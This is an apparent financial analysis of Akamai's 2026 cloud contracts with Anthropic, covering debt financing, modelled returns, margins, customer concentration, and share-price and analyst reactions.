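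Some of the older debt could also come due early. In June Akamai listed $1.7 billion of notes as payable within a year, up from none in December. The amount closely matches the notes it sold in 2025. The most likely explanation is that the stock had risen enough to let holders convert early. Holders seldom do so, because they can usually get more by selling the notes.

When McGowan was asked in August about borrowing more or issuing shares, he said Akamai could still take on a lot more debt if it needed to, and that convertible notes had offered the best terms so far. He added that the company still had an investment-grade credit rating, which helps it rent space from data center owners.

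### Is there enough money?

The table compares the money Akamai can expect to have with its likely spending from July 2026 to the end of 2028. It assumes that operations keep bringing in cash at the pace of the first half of 2026 and that other capital expenditure continues at the pace of the first half of 2025.

| July 2026 to December 2028 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Cash and securities at the start | $4.6 billion |
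| Notes sold in November 2026 | $2.5 billion |
| Cash from operations | $3.2 billion |
| Total available | $10.3 billion |
| Equipment for Anthropic's September order | $5.5 billion |
| Equipment for the May contract (rough estimate) | $0.9 billion |
| GPU purchases announced in August | up to $0.5 billion |
| LayerX, a security company bought in July | $0.2 billion |
| Other capital expenditure | $2.2 billion |
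| Total spending | $9.3 billion |

That would leave about $1 billion, so Akamai can probably finish the construction without borrowing again, though the margin is thin. McGowan says the company has arranged for some of its debt to fall due about every two years, so it will probably have to repay or replace at least one set of notes in this period. The table leaves out revenue from the new contracts, which should help from 2027.

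The remainder would not cover the roughly $4.3 billion of equipment for the optional $9 billion of capacity, so Akamai would almost certainly need to borrow more or issue new shares.

### A simple model of the return

As a simplified example of what the September order might earn, suppose Akamai spends the whole $5.5 billion at once and Anthropic then pays $1.66 billion at the end of each of the next seven years.

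If rent, electricity, repairs and other running costs take 25% of revenue, Akamai keeps $1.24 billion a year. It recovers its $5.5 billion after about 4.4 years and earns a return of about 13% a year. That is equivalent to putting $5.5 billion in a bank account that pays 13% interest and withdrawing $1.24 billion every year until the account is empty after seven years.

If running costs take 40% of revenue, Akamai keeps $994 million a year. Payback then takes about 5.5 years, and the return falls to about 6%. If running costs take 53%, Akamai would barely get its money back.

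This illustration ignores taxes, and in reality Akamai will spend the money over more than two years while revenue builds up gradually. But it is good enough to show which risks matter most, so the next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Case | Return if running costs are 25% | Return if running costs are 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 13% | 6% |
| Service starts a year late | 10% | 5% |
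| Equipment costs 10% more | 10% | 4% |
| Akamai replaces 15% of the equipment after year five | 10% | 3% |
| Akamai sells the equipment for 10% of its cost after year seven | 14% | 8% |

Running costs affect the return more than anything else in the table. A year's delay lowers it by only one to three percentage points, not counting rent during the wait, because the seven-year term also starts a year later.

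If the machines still work after seven years, Akamai could keep renting them out. For example, Anthropic might stay for an eighth year at half the price, while running costs stay the same in dollars. Akamai would then keep another $414 million if running costs had been 25% of the original revenue, but only $166 million if they had been 40%. Old servers use more electricity than new ones for the same work, so at some point it is cheaper to replace them than to keep running them.

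Even a 6% return is well above the 1.7% a year that the May notes cost, but those notes fall due in 2030 and 2032. If service starts at the end of 2027, Akamai won't recover its $5.5 billion until the spring of 2032 in the better case and the middle of 2033 in the worse one. It will have to repay much of the debt with money from its other businesses, or borrow again at market rates. If new debt cost 6%, an order that earned 6% would leave almost nothing for shareholders.

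McGowan says these contracts need a lot of cash at the start and then generate a lot later. That is true in the example, where Akamai spends nothing on new equipment after the first day. But the $1.24 billion a year includes recovering the $5.5 billion Akamai put in, so only about $3.2 billion of the $8.7 billion it keeps over seven years is a gain.

### How does this compare with Akamai's own figures?

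In August, six weeks before Akamai signed the September order, McGowan described the margins on its large cloud contracts in general. He said they applied both to signed contracts and to those the company was negotiating.

McGowan put the cash gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cash costs of providing the service, between the mid-60s and mid-70s percent. Those costs therefore take roughly 25% to 35% of revenue. At 35%, the order in the example would pay for itself in about 5.1 years and return almost 9% a year. The 40% case assumes higher costs than McGowan described, which leaves some room for costs that the cash gross margin excludes, such as sales and administration.

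He also said that operating margins, the share of revenue left after depreciation and other operating expenses, typically range from the low-to-mid 20s to the low 30s. The September order may have trouble reaching that range. Depreciating $5.5 billion of equipment evenly over seven years comes to $786 million a year, or 47% of revenue. A contract with a cash gross margin of 65% would then have an operating margin of at most 18%, and one with 75% at most 28%.

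The two margins in McGowan's ranges are only about 43 percentage points apart, and that gap has to cover depreciation and other expenses. Anthropic's order therefore seems to need more equipment per dollar of revenue than Akamai's typical large contract. Akamai could still reach the range if its direct costs are low or if it depreciates the equipment over a longer period. Over eight years, for example, depreciation would be about 41% of revenue.

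These are adjusted margins, which leave out some costs, mainly the shares Akamai gives its employees. On the same basis, the whole company's operating margin was 25% in the second quarter. So even if the large contracts do as well as McGowan says, they will increase Akamai's revenue without raising its margin much.

Jackson Ader of KeyBanc Capital Markets asked whether rising hardware prices could permanently lower the margins. McGowan replied that Akamai can pass increases on to customers, and that its large contracts generally include a way to adjust for changes in the price of components such as memory. If a customer orders again six months later, it pays a price based on the new hardware cost. Akamai's decision to buy memory early for Anthropic suggests that it would rather not rely on such adjustments for its largest order ever.

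### Profit has already fallen

Akamai's operating margin under standard accounting rules was 7.3% in the second quarter of 2026, down from 14.5% a year earlier, according to Barchart's *Our Top 5 Analyst Questions From Akamai’s Q2 Earnings Call*. Operating income fell from $151 million to $80 million because costs rose by $127 million while revenue rose by $56 million.

McGowan attributed the weaker profit to data center space, depreciation and a larger staff, all to support the cloud business, but space and depreciation account for only about $22 million of the extra costs. Shares given to employees account for another $34 million. Headcount grew 5%, and spending on research, sales and administration rose.

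Anthropic's servers contributed little to the second-quarter fall in profit, because Akamai had yet to buy most of them. They will have a large effect later, because depreciation on the equipment for the September order would be $786 million a year, more than twice what Akamai currently records for its entire network.

The third quarter was better than the second but still weaker than a year earlier. dpa-AFX's *Akamai Technologies Inc Profit Drops In Q3* (2026) reports net income of $117.1 million, or $0.77 per share. Akamai earned $0.97 per share in the third quarter of 2025. Wallace's *Akamai Technologies (NASDAQ:AKAM) Announces Earnings Results* (2026) reports that adjusted earnings fell much less, from $1.86 to $1.77 per share, and beat the $1.67 that analysts expected.

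Akamai forecasts adjusted earnings of $1.50 to $1.70 per share for the fourth quarter, according to *Akamai Technologies (NASDAQ:AKAM) Announces Q4 2026 Earnings Guidance* (Kearing, 2026). Added to the first three quarters, that makes about $6.47 to $6.67 for the year, compared with $7.12 in 2025. Adjusted earnings per share are therefore likely to fall by 6% to 9%, even though revenue is growing.

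In August, McGowan told John DiFucci of Guggenheim Securities that the large contracts would reduce profit at first, because rent starts before revenue does. He expected this to last about a quarter for each contract, or five to six months at the longest.

That is reassuring for a contract that starts all at once, but the September order will start in stages. Suppose Akamai opened a new site every quarter for two years and paid a quarter's rent on each one before it earned any revenue. The company would then be paying for an idle site throughout those two years. Each delay would be short, as McGowan says, but together they would reduce Akamai's profit for two years.

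### How much will Akamai depend on Anthropic?

Once both contracts are fully running, Anthropic should pay Akamai about $1.9 billion a year. That would be about 30% of Akamai's total revenue if the rest of the company stayed at its 2026 size, or about 27% if the rest grew by 5% a year until 2029. The optional $9 billion would raise Anthropic's share to around 40%.

The dependence on Anthropic is even greater within CIS. Adding the $2.2 billion run rate of the 2026 contracts to CIS's existing revenue would make Anthropic the source of roughly 70% of the total.

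Akamai's main protection is that its large contracts are "take-or-pay", meaning that the customer pays for the capacity it reserves even if it doesn't use it. This protects Akamai only to the extent that the customer can pay. McGowan said that Akamai considers a customer's credit quality before it signs a contract.

Anthropic's potential commitments for computing reportedly come to $517 billion. Akamai's $13.4 billion is less than 3% of that. Part of the total may be optional, since the commitments are described as "potential", and the payments will be spread over many years. Even so, Anthropic can meet them only if its revenue keeps growing very fast.

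Anthropic strengthened its finances in November 2026 by going public in a share sale of about $81 billion, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). That is six times its total commitment to Akamai, so it should have no difficulty paying in the first years of the contracts. But it is less than a sixth of the $517 billion, and the arrangement with SpaceX alone costs about $15 billion a year. By the early 2030s, when Akamai will still need several more years of payments to make a profit, Anthropic will have to pay its suppliers mainly from its revenue.

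If Anthropic ran short of money, it would probably start by cutting the arrangements that are easiest to leave, such as the one with SpaceX. This puts Akamai in a better position than some other suppliers. But if Anthropic had far fewer GPUs, it would also run fewer agents and need fewer CPUs, which would give it a strong reason to renegotiate with Akamai.

### What if Anthropic stopped paying?

If Anthropic stopped paying after three years in the $5.5 billion example, Akamai would have recovered $3.7 billion of its $5.5 billion, with running costs at 25% of revenue. To recover the rest in the remaining four years, it would have to rent the machines to other customers for about 52% of what Anthropic had paid. With running costs at 40%, it would need about 78%.

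The first of these looks achievable in a normal market. Ordinary CPU servers are useful to almost any company, and Akamai already rents computing to many. But Anthropic would be most likely to stop paying during a general slump in AI, when other cloud companies would also have idle machines. Rental prices could then fall by more than half.

Akamai would still have to repay its notes, which came to about $10 billion after the November sale. At the pace of early 2026, its operations bring in about $1.3 billion in cash a year, so repaying the notes from that alone would take nearly eight years, even if Akamai spent nothing on equipment. It has some cash in hand and could replace old notes with new ones, but investors would probably demand much better terms from a company that had just lost its biggest customer.

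## How did investors react?

Akamai's stock rose about 27% on May 8, 2026, the day after the company announced its $1.8 billion contract. The stock had lost its entire May gain before the $11.6 billion contract in September, which lifted it only about 3% on the first day. In early November it fell below $80.

The table gives closing prices unless it says otherwise. Prices marked "about" are calculated from reported percentage changes, except the one for May 8.

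| Date in 2026 | Share price | Akamai's news |
|---|---|---|
| May 7 | about $117 | $1.8 billion contract, after the close |
| May 8 | about $149 | |
| June 4 | $158.98 | |
| around June 25 | $113.74 (during the day) | |
| August 6 | about $119 | second-quarter results, after the close |
| August 7 | $110.50 | |
| September 24 | about $110.45 | $11.6 billion contract, after the close |
| September 25 | $113.94 | |
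| November 4 | $85.93 | |
| November 5 | $77.84 | third-quarter results |
| November 6 | $83.09 | |
| November 9 | $80.29 | |
| December 4 | $101.44 (before trading opened) | |

### The jump in May

Akamai has about 144 million shares, so the rise from $117 to $149 added roughly $4.6 billion to its market value. That is two and a half times the contract's $1.8 billion in revenue, only part of which will be profit.

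The contract almost certainly caused most of the 27% rise in Akamai's stock. Akamai published its first-quarter results at the same time, but they only met estimates, according to SiliconANGLE. A market-wide gain of 1% or 2% would also explain very little of the rise. The Next Web calls it the stock's best day in 22 years in its headline, but the largest rally in Akamai's history in its text. The headline is more likely to be right, since the stock was extremely volatile around the dot-com crash.

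Akamai forecast adjusted earnings of $6.40 to $7.15 per share for 2026. At the midpoint of that range, its shares traded at about 17 times 2026 earnings on May 7 and 22 times on May 8. The contract would bring in almost nothing in 2026, so investors were paying for earnings they expected in later years.

The Next Web attributed the reaction to investors having begun to value Akamai as an AI infrastructure company. The contract would add an average of about two-thirds to CIS's annual revenue at the time, and its seven-year term makes revenue far more predictable than delivery contracts do. Leighton also told CNBC that Akamai had "a very strong pipeline" of large customers, which encouraged investors to expect more contracts like this one.

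The Next Web also cautions that the new revenue depends on a single customer, Anthropic, which was growing so fast that its growth could easily slow within seven years. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke of "80x growth" in annualized revenue and usage in the first quarter.

### The slide before September

The stock kept rising for about four weeks. It closed at $158.98 on June 4 and fell 6% the next day, according to FinancialContent's *Akamai Technologies (Nasdaq:AKAM) Stock Quote*. By around June 25 it was at $113.74, according to onvista's *Akamai Technologies Aktie*. That was 28% below the June 4 close, a drop that more than erased the May 8 jump.

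The cause of this fall is unclear. Akamai published no results in June. The stock kept rising for more than two weeks after Akamai announced the sale of $3.5 billion of convertible notes on May 18, which makes the sale a less likely cause. Some investors may have sold to take profits. At its peak of $165.45, the stock had more than doubled from its low of the past year.

Akamai's stock fell again after the company announced its $600 million robotics contract and second-quarter results on August 6. It dropped 7.4% the next day, reducing Akamai's market value by about $1.3 billion, roughly twice the value of the contract. StockStory's *Why Akamai (AKAM) Shares Are Trading Lower Today* (2026) attributes the drop to an operating margin that had almost halved, a revenue forecast 1.4% below analysts' estimates and a lower earnings forecast for the year. Akamai cut the earnings forecast by only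 0.7% at the midpoint, so the other two probably mattered more.

StockStory's *Akamai's Q2 Earnings Call* (2026) highlights five questions that analysts asked on the August call. One was Chatterjee's question about sold-out GPUs. Ader asked how long a contract takes to turn into revenue, and DiFucci asked whether upfront costs would delay the profit. Param Singh of Oppenheimer asked about the need for more data center sites, and Fatima Boolani of Citi asked about the balance between long commitments and short rentals. The five mostly asked how quickly Akamai could supply its cloud and what the company would earn, and none asked whether customers wanted the service.

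Analysts also publish price targets, which are estimates of where a stock will trade, usually in a year's time. UBS raised its target from $125 to $143 on August 7, according to *Akamai Technologies (NASDAQ:AKAM) Price Target Raised to $143.00* (Edgeman, 2026). Three days later, HSBC cut its rating from buy to hold and its target from $171 to $123.

Citigroup cut its price target for Akamai from $160 to $122 on September 4. The new target was still 16% above the market price (Williams, 2026, *Citigroup Issues Pessimistic Forecast for Akamai Technologies (NASDAQ:AKAM) Stock Price*), so the stock must have been at about $105. Piper Sandler had just upgraded the stock while lowering its target from $140 to $125, presumably because the price had fallen further than the firm's estimate of Akamai's value.

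### One night in September

Akamai announced the $11.6 billion contract after the market closed on September 24, and its stock rose by as much as 22% in late trading. Shortly before the market opened the next morning, the stock was still up 15%, at $127.49 (Moadel, 2026, *Akamai Surges 15% on $11.6B Anthropic Cloud Deal*). It peaked at $128.46 and then slipped to $115.42, according to the Hong Kong business newspaper 信報財經新聞 (*與Anthropic達成合作 Akamai股價飆逾16%後回順*).

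The stock almost certainly ended the day at $113.94. *Akamai Technologies’ (AKAM) “Buy” Rating Reiterated at DA Davidson* (Rich, 2026) gives this as the opening price, but the stock was trading far higher at the open.

The contract had added about $2.6 billion to Akamai's market value at the day's peak, but only about $500 million of that gain remained at the close. The remaining gain equaled 4 cents per dollar of the contract, compared with about $2.50 in May.

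Few people trade in the evening or before the market opens, so a few buyers can raise the price sharply. The closing price is a better guide, but a 3% rise is hard to distinguish from the stock's ordinary movements. StockStory's *Akamai (AKAM) Stock Trades Up, Here Is Why* (2026) reports 25 moves of more than 5% in the previous year, or about one every ten trading days.

The general market explains little of the rise. Moadel reports that a fund tracking the S&P 500 was up 0.3% before the market opened, and Akamai's stock usually moves by about 0.6% for each 1% move in the market. Removing this effect leaves a gain of about 3%. But a fund of cloud computing companies was up 2%, so Akamai may have beaten its industry by only about one percentage point.

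Investors seem to have treated the contract mainly as news about Akamai. Cloudflare and CoreWeave each rose about 1% before the market opened. Shares of other cloud companies should have gained more if investors had expected AI companies to buy CPUs from any supplier that had them, and Cloudflare and CoreWeave should have fallen if investors had thought Akamai was taking their business.

Bourne, the Emarketer analyst, told Reuters that Anthropic's potential stake could be seen as "a vote of confidence" in lasting demand for AI cloud services, KSL reports. I don't find this very convincing, because Anthropic got the warrant as part of the deal and doesn't have to buy any shares. Its seven-year commitment to pay for computing is much better evidence of its confidence.

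### Why did the larger contract add less?

A contract adds value for investors only if it earns more than the return they require. In November Akamai projected an after-tax return of 13% a year on its large cloud contracts, according to Wallace. Suppose it spends the $5.5 billion for Anthropic's equipment at once and earns that return through equal yearly cash flows over seven years. If investors require 10% a year, the contract is then worth about $550 million more than it costs, but if they require 13%, it adds no value.

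The $500 million that investors added to Akamai's market value in September looks reasonable, perhaps even generous, because the first part of the warrant alone may cost shareholders about $168 million.

The reaction in May is harder to justify. If the $1.8 billion contract is equally profitable per dollar, it was worth about $85 million to shareholders, less than a fiftieth of the $4.6 billion that investors added to Akamai's market value. Even a contract several times as profitable would be worth far less than that increase. Investors must have been paying mostly for contracts that Akamai hadn't signed yet.

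This fits The Next Web's view that the first contract changed what investors thought Akamai was. A leading AI company had chosen it as a supplier, which few people would have predicted. By September investors already knew this and could concentrate on the terms.

Investors probably expected some further orders, but the jump in late trading suggests that the size of the September contract surprised them. The stock was also lower on September 24 than before the May announcement, which would be odd if its price already included an $11.6 billion contract, although disappointing profits could have hidden the effect. The stock had risen about 5% since September 15, when an Akamai executive sold shares at an average of $105.63, but it moves that much too often for the rise to show that the news had leaked.

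The heavy spending and late revenue are a better explanation for the stock's retreat during the day. The Hong Kong newspaper reports that Akamai expected only $150 million to $300 million of revenue from the contract in 2027, at most about 5% of what the equipment will cost. Moadel warned before the market opened that the spending would come before the revenue and could squeeze margins. Investors who bought on the headline figure the evening before may have changed their minds after studying the details. The newspaper also mentions concern about circular deals, but the warrant involves too little money to explain much of the retreat.

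### The fall in November

Between September 25 and November 4, Akamai's stock fell by a quarter, to $85.93. On November 5 it fell another 9.4%, to $77.84. Akamai's third-quarter results came out the same day, and Wallace reports the fall in an article about them. But Akamai normally publishes results after trading ends, so the stock probably fell before investors had seen them.

The Nasdaq Composite index fell 5.5% that day, The Next Web reported, and Reuters linked the sell-off in technology stocks partly to doubts about the financing of AI spending and the returns on it. Akamai fell about 4 percentage points more than the index. It was spending billions of dollars on AI infrastructure, mostly with borrowed money, so those doubts applied to it more than to the average technology company.

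The fall in the wider market explains less of Akamai's longer decline. On November 4 the Nasdaq was about 7% below its October record, while Akamai's shares had fallen 25% since late September.

Akamai's stock rose 6.7% to $83.09 on November 6, the first full day of trading after the results, according to Ryder (2026), in *Akamai Technologies (NASDAQ:AKAM) Stock Price Target Lowered at KeyCorp*. Adjusted earnings had beaten estimates, and Akamai forecast that CIS revenue would more than double to between $1.1 billion and $1.3 billion in 2027. It expected total revenue to exceed $7 billion in 2028.

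The results also contained bad news. Late equipment and data center delays would push about $30 million of revenue from the fourth quarter into 2027, although Akamai said it had resolved the delays and that the contracts would keep their full value. It also planned to spend about $2.5 billion on equipment and other long-lived assets in the fourth quarter, more than twice its quarterly revenue.

Investors evidently cared more about the forecasts. Akamai's market value rose by about $750 million on November 6, more than the September contract had added on its first day, though part of the gain may have been a rebound from the sell-off.

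On November 5, Akamai's stock traded at about 12 times forecast earnings for 2026, down from 22 times on May 8. The earnings forecast had fallen by only about 3% in those six months, so nearly all of the drop in the share price came from investors paying less for each dollar of forecast earnings. This more than reversed the rise in the stock's valuation in May.

### Analysts who could not agree

Analysts changed their price targets much more than their ratings. In late September, 13 rated the stock a buy, nine a hold and two a sell. After the November results, there was one more buy rating and the same number of holds and sells. The average target fell by 7%, from $149.29 to $138.64, while the stock fell by 27%.

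The table shows some of the changes since the September contract. "Overweight", "sector outperform" and "positive" all roughly mean buy, and "neutral" means hold.

| Date | Firm | Rating | Old target | New target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 25 | Bank of America | buy | $175 | $185 |
| September 25 | JPMorgan | neutral | $158 | $167 |
| September 25 | TD Cowen | hold | $140 | $149 |
| October 21 | Piper Sandler | overweight | $158 | $120 |
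| November 6 | KeyCorp | overweight | $195 | $175 |
| November 6 | Scotiabank | sector outperform | $180 | $120 |
| November 6 | Susquehanna | positive | $140 | $90 |
| November 6 | UBS | neutral | $100 | $90 |
| November 9 | Baird | neutral | $140 | $92 |
| December 4 | HSBC | buy (previously hold) | $91 | $163 |

The three increases on September 25 were $9 or $10 per share, which is about $1.3 billion to $1.4 billion for the whole company. These analysts therefore thought the contract had improved Akamai's prospects more than the market thought it had, though JPMorgan and TD Cowen still didn't recommend buying the stock.

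Analysts' cuts to their price targets in November mostly followed the fall in Akamai's share price. Susquehanna kept its positive rating even though its new target was only 8% above the latest closing price. KeyCorp's target was almost twice UBS's, though both firms had seen the same results. The gap is understandable because so much of Akamai's value depends on revenue that will arrive in 2028 and later.

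Baird cut its price target before trading on November 9, and the stock closed 3.4% lower that day, at $80.29, according to AktienCheck's *Akamai Aktie*. Kearing (2026) calls the cut a downgrade in its headline, *Akamai Technologies (NASDAQ:AKAM) Shares Gap Down on Analyst Downgrade*, but Baird kept its neutral rating and changed only the target.

By the morning of December 4 the stock had recovered to $101.44, 26% above its November 9 close but still below its price before either contract with Anthropic. For reasons unrelated to Anthropic's orders, HSBC upgraded the stock to buy that day and raised its price target by 79%, the largest increase in the table. According to 4investors' *Akamai Aktie* (2026), HSBC's analysts think AI models have become so good at difficult mathematics that they may threaten existing encryption, which could force companies and governments to spend heavily on security.
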